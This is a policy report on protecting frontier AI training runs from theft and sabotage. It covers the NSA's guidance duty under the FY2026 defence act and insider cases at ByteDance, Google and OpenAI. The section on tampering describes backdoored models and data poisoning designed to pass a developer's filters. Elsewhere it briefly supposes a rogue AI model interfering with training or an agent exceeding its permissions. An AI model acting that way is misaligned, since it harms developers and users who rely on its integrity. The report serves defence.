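# Detecting and responding to cyber threats against frontier AI training runs: what a national-security agency could learn and do

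## What happens in a frontier training run, and what could an attacker take or change?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A training run is the continuous computation that produces it from data, usually over weeks or months. The output is a very long list of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who holds the weights can run or alter the model, so a hostile state has reason to copy them, damage them during training, or plant hidden behaviour in them. In 2025 the US Congress directed the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and helps defend sensitive government networks, to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage.

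Specialists already rank the threat from states high. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should do. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first in importance. Some of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, but they do not list deterrence among the recommendations that match its business.

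### From raw data to release

A training run begins with staff and contracted data workers gathering text, code, images and audio from across the internet. They remove duplicates and harmful material, then put the rest into a standard format. For language models, that means splitting text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The filters matter to an attacker as much as the data, because only documents that pass them reach the model.

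In the next stage, pretraining, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples. The result is a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not yet adapted to any particular use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). It estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 (a parameter is, roughly, one weight) used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days, or about 21 million GPU-hours. It also describes a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

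Pretraining happens in stages, so new data and new code enter a run long after it has started. In the ByteDance account, engineers test changes in a small warm-up run and then scale up on general text. They next shift the data mixture towards science, mathematics and code, and then lengthen the passages the model can handle, for example from 8,000 tokens to 256,000. Some runs finish on a small, carefully chosen set of data.

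Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers fine-tune it on worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward signal strengthens the good ones. Human raters provide the signal for matters of taste or safety, while an automatic check can provide it for mathematics and programming. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then combine the model with filters, search and other tools, and release it. They either offer it through a website or programming interface, which keeps the weights private, or publish the weights. After release, feedback from users often goes into later updates.

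### One training step

Behind all of this lies one operation that the machines repeat over and over. The software draws a batch of examples from the data. For each position in the text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software compares this prediction with the token that actually follows. The penalty for a poor prediction is the loss. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, then

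loss = −ln(p)

so a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3 and a probability of 0.5 about 0.7. The software then calculates the gradient: for every weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Each weight moves a small distance in the opposite direction:

w(new) = w(old) − η × g

Here w is the weight, g its gradient and η the learning rate, a small number that the engineers choose. In practice they use a refinement such as Adam, which also keeps running averages of past gradients. Those averages are part of the "optimizer state". Wan and colleagues say Adam needs six times as much memory as the weights.

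No single chip can hold a frontier model, so engineers split it across a group of chips and run many such groups side by side, each with a complete copy of the model and its own share of the batch. With N copies, each one computes its own gradient, and before any of them updates, the network has to deliver the average to all:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Without that exchange, the copies would drift apart and soon become N different models. But the exchange also means that every chip must wait for the slowest, and that a corrupted gradient from one machine enters the average and reaches every copy. If that gradient contains the error value that computers return for an undefined calculation, the whole average becomes undefined. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), from engineers at Meta, presents software for this exchange on clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs, with tests on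 the company's Llama 4 model.

Hardware fails often at this scale, so the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and optimizer state that the run can restart from. It commonly saves one every 30 minutes or every 100 steps, and ByteDance's system can save one at every step.

### What the run leaves behind, and who handles it

By the end a developer has accumulated far more than a finished model.

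| Asset | Contents | People and firms with access |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Web pages, licensed collections, human ratings, synthetic examples | Data vendors and labellers, data engineers, storage operators |
| Code and settings | Architecture, data mixture, learning rates, custom routines for the chips | Research and engineering staff, AI coding agents, suppliers of software libraries |
| Checkpoints | Weights and optimizer state at many points in the run | Infrastructure engineers, cloud and storage operators |
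| Logs and telemetry | Loss, gradient size, hardware errors, network traffic | Engineers on call, cloud operators, suppliers of monitoring tools |
| Final weights | The model after post-training | Product and release staff, companies that host the model |

The weights are small relative to what they cost to produce. A 405-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight takes up about 0.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A full checkpoint, which includes the optimizer state, would be closer to six terabytes using ByteDance's ratio of checkpoint size to model size, and a long run produces many of them. Code, settings and logs are much smaller still, but together they reveal the training methods, which would let a rival build a similar model without repeating the failed experiments.

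Access extends beyond the developer's own staff. Some developers rent their computers rather than own them, and the data centre's operator then controls the machines that hold the developer's weights. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a three-way "trust dilemma": users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights protected from sabotage, and operators need to protect their machines from customers' code. Each server contains a baseboard management controller, a small processor through which administrators can restart the machine, change its start-up settings and install firmware. It works independently of the operating system, so an intruder who controls it can bypass many of the usual defences.

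Attackers can also get in through the software supply chain. In December 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the public index from which Python programmers download software. It had the same name as a component of PyTorch, one of the most widely used AI libraries, and the standard installer gave the public copy priority. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reports that the package collected usernames, system settings and files from home directories and sent them out. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous AI agents as insiders, alongside employees, contractors and administrators.

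### Theft, tampering and interruption

Information security classifies harms by which of three properties they damage. Confidentiality means that only authorized people have access to secrets, integrity means that data and systems are free of unauthorized changes, and availability means that they work when their owner needs them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies this scheme to AI, and it fits a training run well.

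Theft of weights or methods destroys confidentiality, which the developer cannot restore. An intruder with a storage administrator's password could copy a checkpoint in the last weeks of pretraining, well before release, and would then have most of what the developer had paid for. The thief could even continue the run if they also had the optimizer state, the matching code and enough chips. An engineer can take methods to a new employer without copying any files, for example by remembering the main points of a data mixture.

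An attacker could tamper with a model at almost any stage of training. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish model sabotage, which makes the model less capable, from model subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Their example of subversion is a coding model that inserts exploitable bugs only when it recognizes signs of American software, such as naming styles peculiar to federal contractors. An outsider could attempt this during data collection by publishing poisoned code where the developer is likely to gather it, but could not control what gets through the filters. An insider would be more likely to succeed by poisoning the post-training data, because most of it is private and the insider can study the filters first. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) adds that a rogue employee or AI model could interfere with synthetic data, the practice environments for reinforcement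 learning, the training code, and the AI systems that score a model's answers. An attacker could also train a poisoned model elsewhere and substitute its weights for the genuine ones between two stages.

One of these harms can lead to another. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, operatives first break in and learn how the company's filters behave, then flood public repositories with material designed to pass them. A seemingly modest theft of methods may therefore be preparation for poisoning.

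Attacks on availability stop a run or slow it down. During pretraining, an attacker might disable a data centre's cooling or alter the communication software so that every step takes slightly longer. Companies also train single models across several sites, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could intercept or manipulate traffic on the long-distance links between them. Banerjee and Aarne think availability is already well protected because outages lose companies revenue and customers. That argument is persuasive for a product already on sale, but a delayed training run has no customers to complain. Developers do work hard to keep their chips busy, but the engineering that Wan and colleagues describe is aimed at accidents. It kept ByteDance's three-month run productive for up to 97 per cent of the time, which still means nearly three days were lost. Slow starts are also common. *From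 Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that a data-loading bottleneck stretched initialization to more than eight hours during the training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model. If an attacker delayed a run by another day, the delay might not stand out.

The word "sabotage" applies to two of these properties, since it covers both slowing a run and degrading the resulting model. The difference matters to a defender because operators notice a stopped run within minutes or hours, while a degraded or subverted model may reach the public undetected.

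### How a run differs from ordinary corporate computing

A training run concentrates months of work in one file, with earlier versions in the checkpoint store. Most companies spread their valuable information over many databases and applications, so a thief who gets into one gains only part of it.

The software around that file keeps changing, so it is hard to freeze it, test a new version for weeks and investigate any departure, as a bank can with its payment system. On one ByteDance job with 1,000 GPUs, engineers and faults caused 28 starts in ten days. Across all the company's language-model jobs, Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 manual restarts in three months for adjustments to code or data. A one-month run on 9,600 GPUs had 31 such restarts, about one a day, while a three-month run had 20. One restart may include several changes, because the system holds routine updates until the next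 failure or, by default, for at most 24 hours. Malicious code would arrive by the same route as dozens of legitimate improvements, though the system records every modification in a database, which would help an investigator afterwards.

Inside a training cluster, a stolen copy of the weights would travel among legitimate transfers of the same kind and size. Each machine in ByteDance's cluster has eight network links of 400 gigabits per second, enough in principle to move a 0.8-terabyte set of weights in about two seconds, though the copy would still have to leave the cluster through much slower external connections. Guo and Tomlinson observe that the scale and speed of these systems make logging and real-time anomaly detection very hard, and that there are no established security standards specific to AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards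 for AI* recommends starting, for now, from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and documenting where the networks that link the chips, and those that manage them, need different controls.

The hardest difference from ordinary software is that the result of a training run is difficult to check. An accountant can check a payroll program against the rules it is supposed to follow, and a programmer can read the line that went wrong. A model's behaviour is not written line by line but forms in its weights during training, and Bengio and colleagues note that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. Good test scores show that a model has learned what the tests measure, but not what else it has learned. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, points out that a hidden backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears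 only when a particular trigger is present, stays dormant in normal testing. The report also says that no single organization can practicably vet all the public datasets and third-party models on which AI developers now rely, so inspecting the inputs does not rule out a backdoor either.

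## What has Congress told the National Security Agency to do?

Congress has told the NSA's director to write and publish guidance on defending AI against hostile states. The instruction is in section 6601 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the annual defence policy law, which took effect on 18 December 2025. The section does not let the agency inspect a training run or demand information from a developer, and it sets no deadline for the guidance.

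### From a playbook to guidance

Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (H.R. 3919) in the House on 11 June 2025 with another Republican and two Democrats. The bill would have required the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook", a set of strategies for protecting "covered AI technologies" from theft. It defines these as advanced AI whose theft the NSA director judges would gravely threaten national security. Its examples are systems that match or exceed human experts in fields such as cyber offence, biological and nuclear matters, or self-improvement.

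The playbook would have identified weaknesses in AI data centres and among developers, identified the information that would most help a thief, and set out strategies to "detect, prevent, and respond to cyber threats". It would also have considered whether any level of security requires substantial government involvement in developing AI, and described a hypothetical government-run project. The bill says that its clause on security levels does not authorize regulation or enforcement.

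Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a counterpart, S. 3202, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, on 19 November 2025. It keeps the House bill's definition of covered technologies almost word for word. It replaces the playbook with "security guidance", omits both clauses on government involvement, and covers sabotage as well as theft. It also extends beyond the developer to the whole AI supply chain, which it defines to include training data, software frameworks and the computers used for training. The NSA would have had to prepare classified briefings for service providers and consult, where appropriate, agencies such as the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and the AI standards centre at NIST.

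Section 6601 became law a month later and is much shorter than either bill. Its text, which the public archive of AI legislation AGORA reproduces in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), amends section 6504 of the previous year's intelligence authorization act, the statute on the NSA's AI security centre. The director must now do the following in developing the guidance:

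- identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI, with a focus on the security problems peculiar to protecting it from theft or sabotage by nation-state adversaries;
- identify the parts of the supply chain, or of the development process, that would advance an adversary's own AI or let it compromise American systems;
- identify strategies to "identify, protect, detect, respond, and recover" from adversaries' cyber threats.

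The enacted wording is closer to the Senate bill than to the House bill. Both the law and the Senate bill use those five verbs, which are the classic functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide that many organizations follow. Both also name confidentiality, integrity and availability, so the law covers a stolen checkpoint, a poisoned dataset and a stalled run.

### Where the law departs from the House bill

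| | H.R. 3919 (June 2025) | S. 3202 (November 2025) | Section 6601 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | "AI Security Playbook" | Security guidance | Security guidance |
| Harm | Theft | Theft and sabotage | Theft in the main duty; theft and sabotage in the elements |
| Adversary | Nation-states and other highly resourced actors | The same | Nation-state adversaries |
| Contact with developers | Mandatory, including interviews and site visits | Mandatory, including interviews and site visits | Optional and voluntary |
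| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | After 180 and 365 days | None in the section |
| Government's role in development | Analysis of security levels and a hypothetical project | Omitted | Omitted |
| Publication | Unclassified and public versions, optional classified annex | The same, plus classified briefing materials | "Shall publish", at unclassified or classified levels |

The addition of sabotage matters most for the security of training runs. The House bill defines technology theft as unauthorized acquisition, replication or appropriation. An attacker who corrupts gradients or plants a backdoor acquires nothing, so the definition does not cover the attack. The NSA could still have dealt with tampering under the bill's broader clause on cyber threats, but the bill would not have required it to.

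The guidance probably has to cover sabotage as well as theft, although the law's wording is not entirely consistent. The new duty that the law adds to section 6504 mentions only "technology theft", which could be read as limiting the guidance to theft. But the detailed elements mention "theft or sabotage". Those elements are mandatory, and one of them concerns compromise of integrity and availability, which an attacker can achieve without stealing anything. The Congressional Research Service's summary, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), also describes the guidance as a defence against "theft or sabotage".

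The law covers fewer kinds of attacker than the House bill. A wealthy criminal group that broke into a training cluster would count as a threat actor under the bill, but under section 6601 it would count only if it worked for a state. This probably makes little practical difference, because a developer that finds altered training code seldom knows at first who altered it, and controls that stop a foreign intelligence service will usually stop a criminal too. The restriction could matter more for the agency's choice of examples, since guidance on state espionage need not consider a disgruntled employee acting alone or an AI agent that exceeds its permissions.

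The House bill would have given the agency far more contact with developers. Its staff would have reviewed companies' safety frameworks, interviewed experts, held roundtables and visited the facilities where developers build AI. They would also have worked with a federally funded research centre that had already studied how to protect models from states. Under section 6601, the director "may collaborate, on a voluntary basis" with companies, researchers and other agencies, and may provide computing resources for that work. The agency could therefore comply with the section without ever visiting a training cluster, although its guidance would probably be worse.

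Section 6601 sets no deadline, so Congress has no missed date to ask the NSA about. If the House bill's schedule had applied from the day the section took effect, the NSA would have owed Congress a progress report by 18 March 2026 and a final report by 14 September. Under the Senate schedule, the final report would be due on 18 December. *The NDAA*, a commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) for the Institute for Law & AI, shows that other parts of the same defence act do have dates. The Pentagon must finish a framework for assessing its AI models by June 2027, and a steering committee on advanced AI must report by 31 January 2027. Having a date does not guarantee visible progress, though. The committee's members were supposed to be in place by 1 April 2026, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that it existed.

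### The "core insights" misreading

Under the House bill, the NSA would identify components or information that would meaningfully help a threat actor develop covered AI technologies. The bill's list of these includes the models themselves and core insights about training, inference and engineering. Fox News misinterpreted the reference to core insights in *Rep. LaHood says new AI bill directs NSA to create 'security playbook'*. It reported that the agency must develop "core insights" into how advanced systems are trained in order "to identify potential interferences", but the bill contains no such instruction.

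The confusion may have started with a misreading of "inferences" as "interference". The clause refers to "the inferences made by such systems", where inference is the use of a trained model to produce answers. The word "interference" does not appear in the bill.

The clause concerns priorities for protection. The agency might ask whether a stolen data mixture would save a rival more time than a stolen routine for coordinating chips, or whether a record of failed experiments is worth more than either. A developer that knows the answers can put its strictest controls on the files that would help a rival most. A thief could use the same information to choose what to steal, which is a good reason for the bill to allow detailed methods and intelligence assessments to go into a classified annex.

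Section 6601 no longer uses the phrase, but it still assigns much of the same task. Its second element covers any part of the development process that would contribute to an adversary's progress, which is broad enough to include training methods.

Even so, anyone carrying out the clauses on detection, in both the bill and the law, needs to understand training. Suppose the loss falls abruptly in the sixth week of a run. The engineers may have expected the fall if they had just moved from general web text to computer code, which is often easier to predict. If they have changed nothing, someone may have altered the data. The loss curve can look the same in both cases, so only a person who knows the training schedule can interpret it. Restarts are also so routine in runs like ByteDance's that an analyst without the record of planned changes could easily overlook an unexplained one.

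To write guidance, the NSA needs to understand how training runs normally behave, which measurements are informative and where an attacker could intervene. It can learn much of this from published research, interviews and experiments on smaller models. To judge whether someone has tampered with a particular company's run, it would also need that company's schedule, change records and telemetry. Section 6601 supports the work on guidance but gives the agency no right to those records, so the NSA can help with a live run only if the developer consents.

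### The agency's remit and its centre

The NSA set up the Artificial Intelligence Security Center in 2023, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The centre is part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, through which the NSA works with companies. The centre's current page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, describes its purpose as promoting secure AI within "National Security Systems and the Defense Industrial Base". National security systems are, broadly, government systems that handle classified information or are critical to military and intelligence work. The defence industrial base consists of the companies that supply the armed forces.

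A frontier training run does not clearly fall within that remit, because a developer may sell models to the Pentagon and still train them on commercial machines for a mostly civilian market. But the centre also describes a wider goal of defending the nation's AI through "Intel-Driven collaboration" with industry, universities and other agencies, and section 6601 now gives the agency an explicit task that reaches private developers. The page defines AI security as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", and lists training data and training frameworks among the things that need protection beyond ordinary cybersecurity.

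The NSA can warn AI developers, advise them and share what it knows about foreign hackers, but it is not their regulator. Section 6601 contains no licensing requirements, inspection powers or penalties. The executive branch has also chosen a voluntary approach. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the order, signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary framework for collaboration with AI developers.

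The government has more leverage over companies that sell to it. Section 1513 of the defence act requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI that covers insider threats, data poisoning and tampering, and to apply it to contractors through procurement rules or similar action. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon must weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in AI development. A company that wants defence contracts may face binding conditions from the Pentagon on matters where the NSA can only advise.

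The centre's new name comes from *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The order's text, which the Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, describes the older term as inadequate for what modern systems can do.

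In the order, "super intelligence" covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, as MeriTalk explains in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The official term therefore includes modest systems as well as frontier models, whereas researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. The order applies only to non-statutory documents and does not require agencies to revise earlier regulations, contracts or historical papers. Section 6601 still uses the term "artificial intelligence", and the NSA's duty under it is unchanged. The president's science adviser has 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition and assess whether Congress should amend the statutes. Until Congress acts, anyone searching for the agency's work in this field has to use both terms.

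### What the agency has published

The NSA issues most of its advice as cybersecurity information sheets, short technical documents that carry no legal force. The sheets on AI include the following.

| Date | Title | Issued by |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | The centre, with US and foreign partners |
| 22 May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | The centre, with partners |
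| 3 December 2025 | *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* | US and allied agencies, including the centre |
| 20 May 2026 | *Model Context Protocol (MCP): Security Design Considerations for AI-Driven Automation* | NSA |

The 2024 sheet was the centre's first publication. *NSA offers advice to strengthen AI system security* (Intelligence Community News) says the sheet is for owners of national security systems and defence companies that will run AI "designed and developed by an external entity", so its advice is for buyers of models. *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems* (Industrial Cyber) names the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI among the partners.

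The NSA's *AI Data Security* is more relevant to training because it covers the data that AI systems learn from and use. According to Fox News, its recommendations include digital signatures and records of where data came from. The centre addressed it especially to defence organizations that use AI or plan to.

The later sheets have less to do with the training cluster. One is joint guidance on operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes, such as pumps and power stations. The NSA's *Press Releases & Statements* dates it to 3 December 2025, two weeks before section 6601 became law, so it cannot be a response to the new duty. Another sheet, listed in the NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance*, is on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. It came out after the law passed, but it covers the use of models that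 already exist.

By mid-November 2026, the guidance that section 6601 requires had not appeared publicly. The NSA issued another information sheet in October, but ExecutiveGov describes it as advice on operational technology. The sheet recommends "zero trust", the practice of continuously verifying every user and device on the assumption that an intruder may already be inside.

No public document exists, but the agency may still have written the guidance. Under section 6601, the director "shall publish" it, but may also decide which agencies, researchers and companies should receive it and whether to classify it. A few large developers could already have a classified version. A university laboratory, smaller AI company or data-centre supplier without cleared staff could make little use of that version, and outside experts could not check its technical advice.

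### What the fiscal 2027 bills would change

Both chambers' intelligence committees have proposed new work for the centre. The Senate committee reported its version of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), S. 4615, on 20 May 2026. Section 701 would create a three-year pilot programme through which the centre could share intelligence with companies. Unlike section 6601, it describes attacks on training in some detail. The threat information it covers includes foreign efforts to "sabotage or otherwise clandestinely degrade" AI systems, their training data, their software libraries or the computers that train them.

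The programme would complement the guidance rather than replace it, because section 701 limits the sharing mechanism to intelligence and threat information and forbids it to set standards, requirements or best practices. To take part, a developer would have to provide AI services to the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department. The definition of a participant also requires a "United States citizen", a phrase that suits a person better than a company, although the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) says that the programme is for frontier AI developers.

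Section 704 would direct the centre to offer private and academic researchers a test-bed for AI security research, including tests of models before deployment. This could help with the knowledge problem by, for instance, letting researchers tamper with small training runs and measure which changes show up in the telemetry. The committee's summary does not mention experiments of that kind.

The House bill, H.R. 9624 (2026), dates from 9 July. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) announced on 20 July that it had approved the bill, which would "codify and expand" the centre's role. According to the committee, the bill would also strengthen requirements for sharing information on AI threats and safety.

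These proposals were not yet law in mid-November. The intelligence acts for the two previous years passed as parts of the annual defence act, and the 2027 versions may pass the same way. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress still had to negotiate and pass the defence act. It also reported that disputes over spending and Iran were unresolved and that control of both chambers was about to change hands. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Armed Services Committee, expected Congress to settle the act together with defence spending. If section 701 became law in December, the NSA would have 180 days to set up the pilot, so developers might not receive intelligence through it until June 2027.

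## What attacks on AI developers are known, and how were they discovered?

The attacks on AI developers with the fullest public record involve insiders, although Congress wrote section 6601 with hostile states in mind. Insiders disrupted training work at ByteDance and at a smaller Beijing company. A Google engineer stole training methods, and US prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of secretly recording meetings. Much less is publicly known about intrusions by outsiders.

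### Damage to training work

In August 2024 ByteDance dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, whom it accused of tampering with code to disrupt model training. Tian worked on the team that develops technology for ByteDance's commercial products. The company said he tampered with the code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. In November it sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology, the technology news site TechNode reported.

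By then rumours had put the damage at millions of dollars and more than 8,000 GPUs. ByteDance called those figures "seriously exaggerated", according to Reuters' *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says*. The company said the tampering had affected a research project but no official projects. Tian at first denied the accusation. A company insider told Yicai, a Chinese financial news service, that Tian had blamed another intern and reported defamation to the police.

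Two years later, in a podcast released on 12 October 2026, he gave a different account and admitted stopping another intern's training jobs with a program that a chatbot had written for him. *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒* (杨, 2026) quotes him as saying that he did this by hand, about five times over roughly ten days. He said the other intern had been stopping colleagues' jobs and the team's leaders had not intervened.

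Former colleagues responded almost at once with a long report describing something far more serious. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) summarizes the report, and warns that it gives one side's account and that Tian had not publicly responded to the new details. According to the report, the interference began in March 2024 in an image-generation project that used fewer than 100 GPUs, then moved to a video model training on several hundred GPUs. That run at first broke down every two or three days, and later every two or three hours. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock, and suspected the network equipment and the software's numerical precision. Tian attended their daily meetings, so the colleagues believe he knew what they would check next.

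According to the report, an operations engineer was checking the machines one at a time early on 30 July. On one that kept failing, the team found that someone had altered a file in a standard software library. Login records showed that Tian was the only person besides the machine's usual users who had been on it at the relevant times. The next day, investigators found scripts in his storage space that matched the faults. If the report is accurate, the team had known from its telemetry for months that something was wrong, but identified the cause only by inspecting the software on a single machine and checking who had logged in.

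A Beijing court has since ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan and return his internship pay, treating the matter as a breach of contract. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ifeng also checked three people who had signed the report and found that two were joint first authors of the video project. They therefore probably saw the failures, but this does not prove who caused them. Both sides had an interest in how the damage was described, since ByteDance had a commercial reason to play it down and the colleagues had lost months of work. Tian's admission is the strongest evidence of deliberate interference, but it covers only about ten days.

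Chinese courts have gone further in the case of an engineer surnamed Wang, who deleted 89 terabytes of another department's files at a Beijing technology company. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) draws on an account that China's top prosecutors released. Wang's department had moved its data to a new cluster and told staff three times that it would give up its right to use the old one. On 3 September 2024, Wang logged in to the old cluster with his existing password, ran a command with full administrator rights to delete the files, and went home.

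Maintenance staff noticed something abnormal 17 hours later and stopped the command. By then the company had lost years of training material and its own models, and its training system had stopped working. Wang said he thought the files were no longer needed. Prosecutors found messages in which he had agreed to let an acquaintance use the company's computers for a private model, and concluded that he had been clearing space for it. In March 2026 a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal.

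Wang did this without special skill, using a password that should have stopped working weeks earlier. He also seems to have had no wish to harm the company's models, so a developer that looked only for people with a motive for sabotage would have missed him.

### Theft of methods

The theft at Google lasted much longer. Linwei Ding joined the company in 2019 and worked on software for its supercomputing data centres, which gave him legitimate access to confidential designs. From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 he uploaded files to a personal account on Google's cloud service, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described the company's AI chips, the software that lets chips communicate, the software that coordinates thousands of them, and a custom network card. The first indictment covered more than 500 files and a later one more than 1,000.

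The stolen files covered training methods, describing how to build and run the machines that train models. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China that proposed to develop such systems. One of its documents cited his experience with Google's platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Prosecutors said Ding disguised the files before uploading them so that Google would not recognize what he was copying. Using Google's own cloud probably also helped him avoid notice, because the company's engineers have many legitimate reasons to send data there. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports from court documents that Google learned of the uploads in December 2023 and that an internal investigator questioned him. He replied that the files were evidence of his work and that he did not intend to leave Google.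 He soon booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google then learned that he had presented his own company at an investor conference in China. The FBI obtained warrants to search his house and his cloud account.

More than 18 months passed between the first upload and that conversation. Google's records of Ding's presence at work during this period were misleading. Prosecutors say he had someone else scan his badge while he was in China.

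In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The trial judge, Vince Chhabria, later threw out the espionage part of the verdict, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported on 20 August. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he reasoned that the evidence could not show beyond a reasonable doubt that Ding "knew or intended" during the months at issue that he would benefit the Chinese government.

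On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The judge said the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect how serious the theft was. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

Ding is appealing, and in October the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, counts five sanctioned Chinese entities. The government can impose sanctions without meeting the criminal standard of proof, so the sanctions do not revive the espionage case.

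The overturned counts matter for the NSA because section 6601 is about nation-state adversaries. After an 11-day trial and searches of Ding's accounts, prosecutors could not prove that he meant to help a government. A security team that noticed the first uploads in 2022 would have known far less about his intent.

Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. He has pleaded not guilty and is presumed innocent. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that staff found the device on about 30 September 2026, plugged into the back of a television and wrapped in toilet paper. Executives often discussed proprietary research and technical progress in that room, so a listener could have learned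 about training methods without access to the computers that held them.

OpenAI found the recorder during a routine check, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the Financial Times. The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports that cameras elsewhere in the building placed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September. OpenAI then worked with the FBI, and a camera since added to the room recorded him looking behind the television on 5 October. Investigators also found that, about six weeks before staff discovered the recorder, he had asked one of the company's internal AI agents which rooms hosted important meetings.

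The company found this device about two days after its installation, but prosecutors allege that the recording had begun weeks earlier. They say Alfozan recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September and had more than 160 hours of audio on his laptop. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that prosecutors also found photographs on his phone of at least one other concealed recorder.

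The evidence of a link to the Saudi government is weaker than the first official statements implied. In October prosecutors told the court that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly encouraged Alfozan to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and the judge refused him bail. In November the prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. On 24 November the same judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At that hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer, but Alfozan is charged only with intercepting conversations. His lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer. The trial is set for 20 January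 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

### Intrusions from outside

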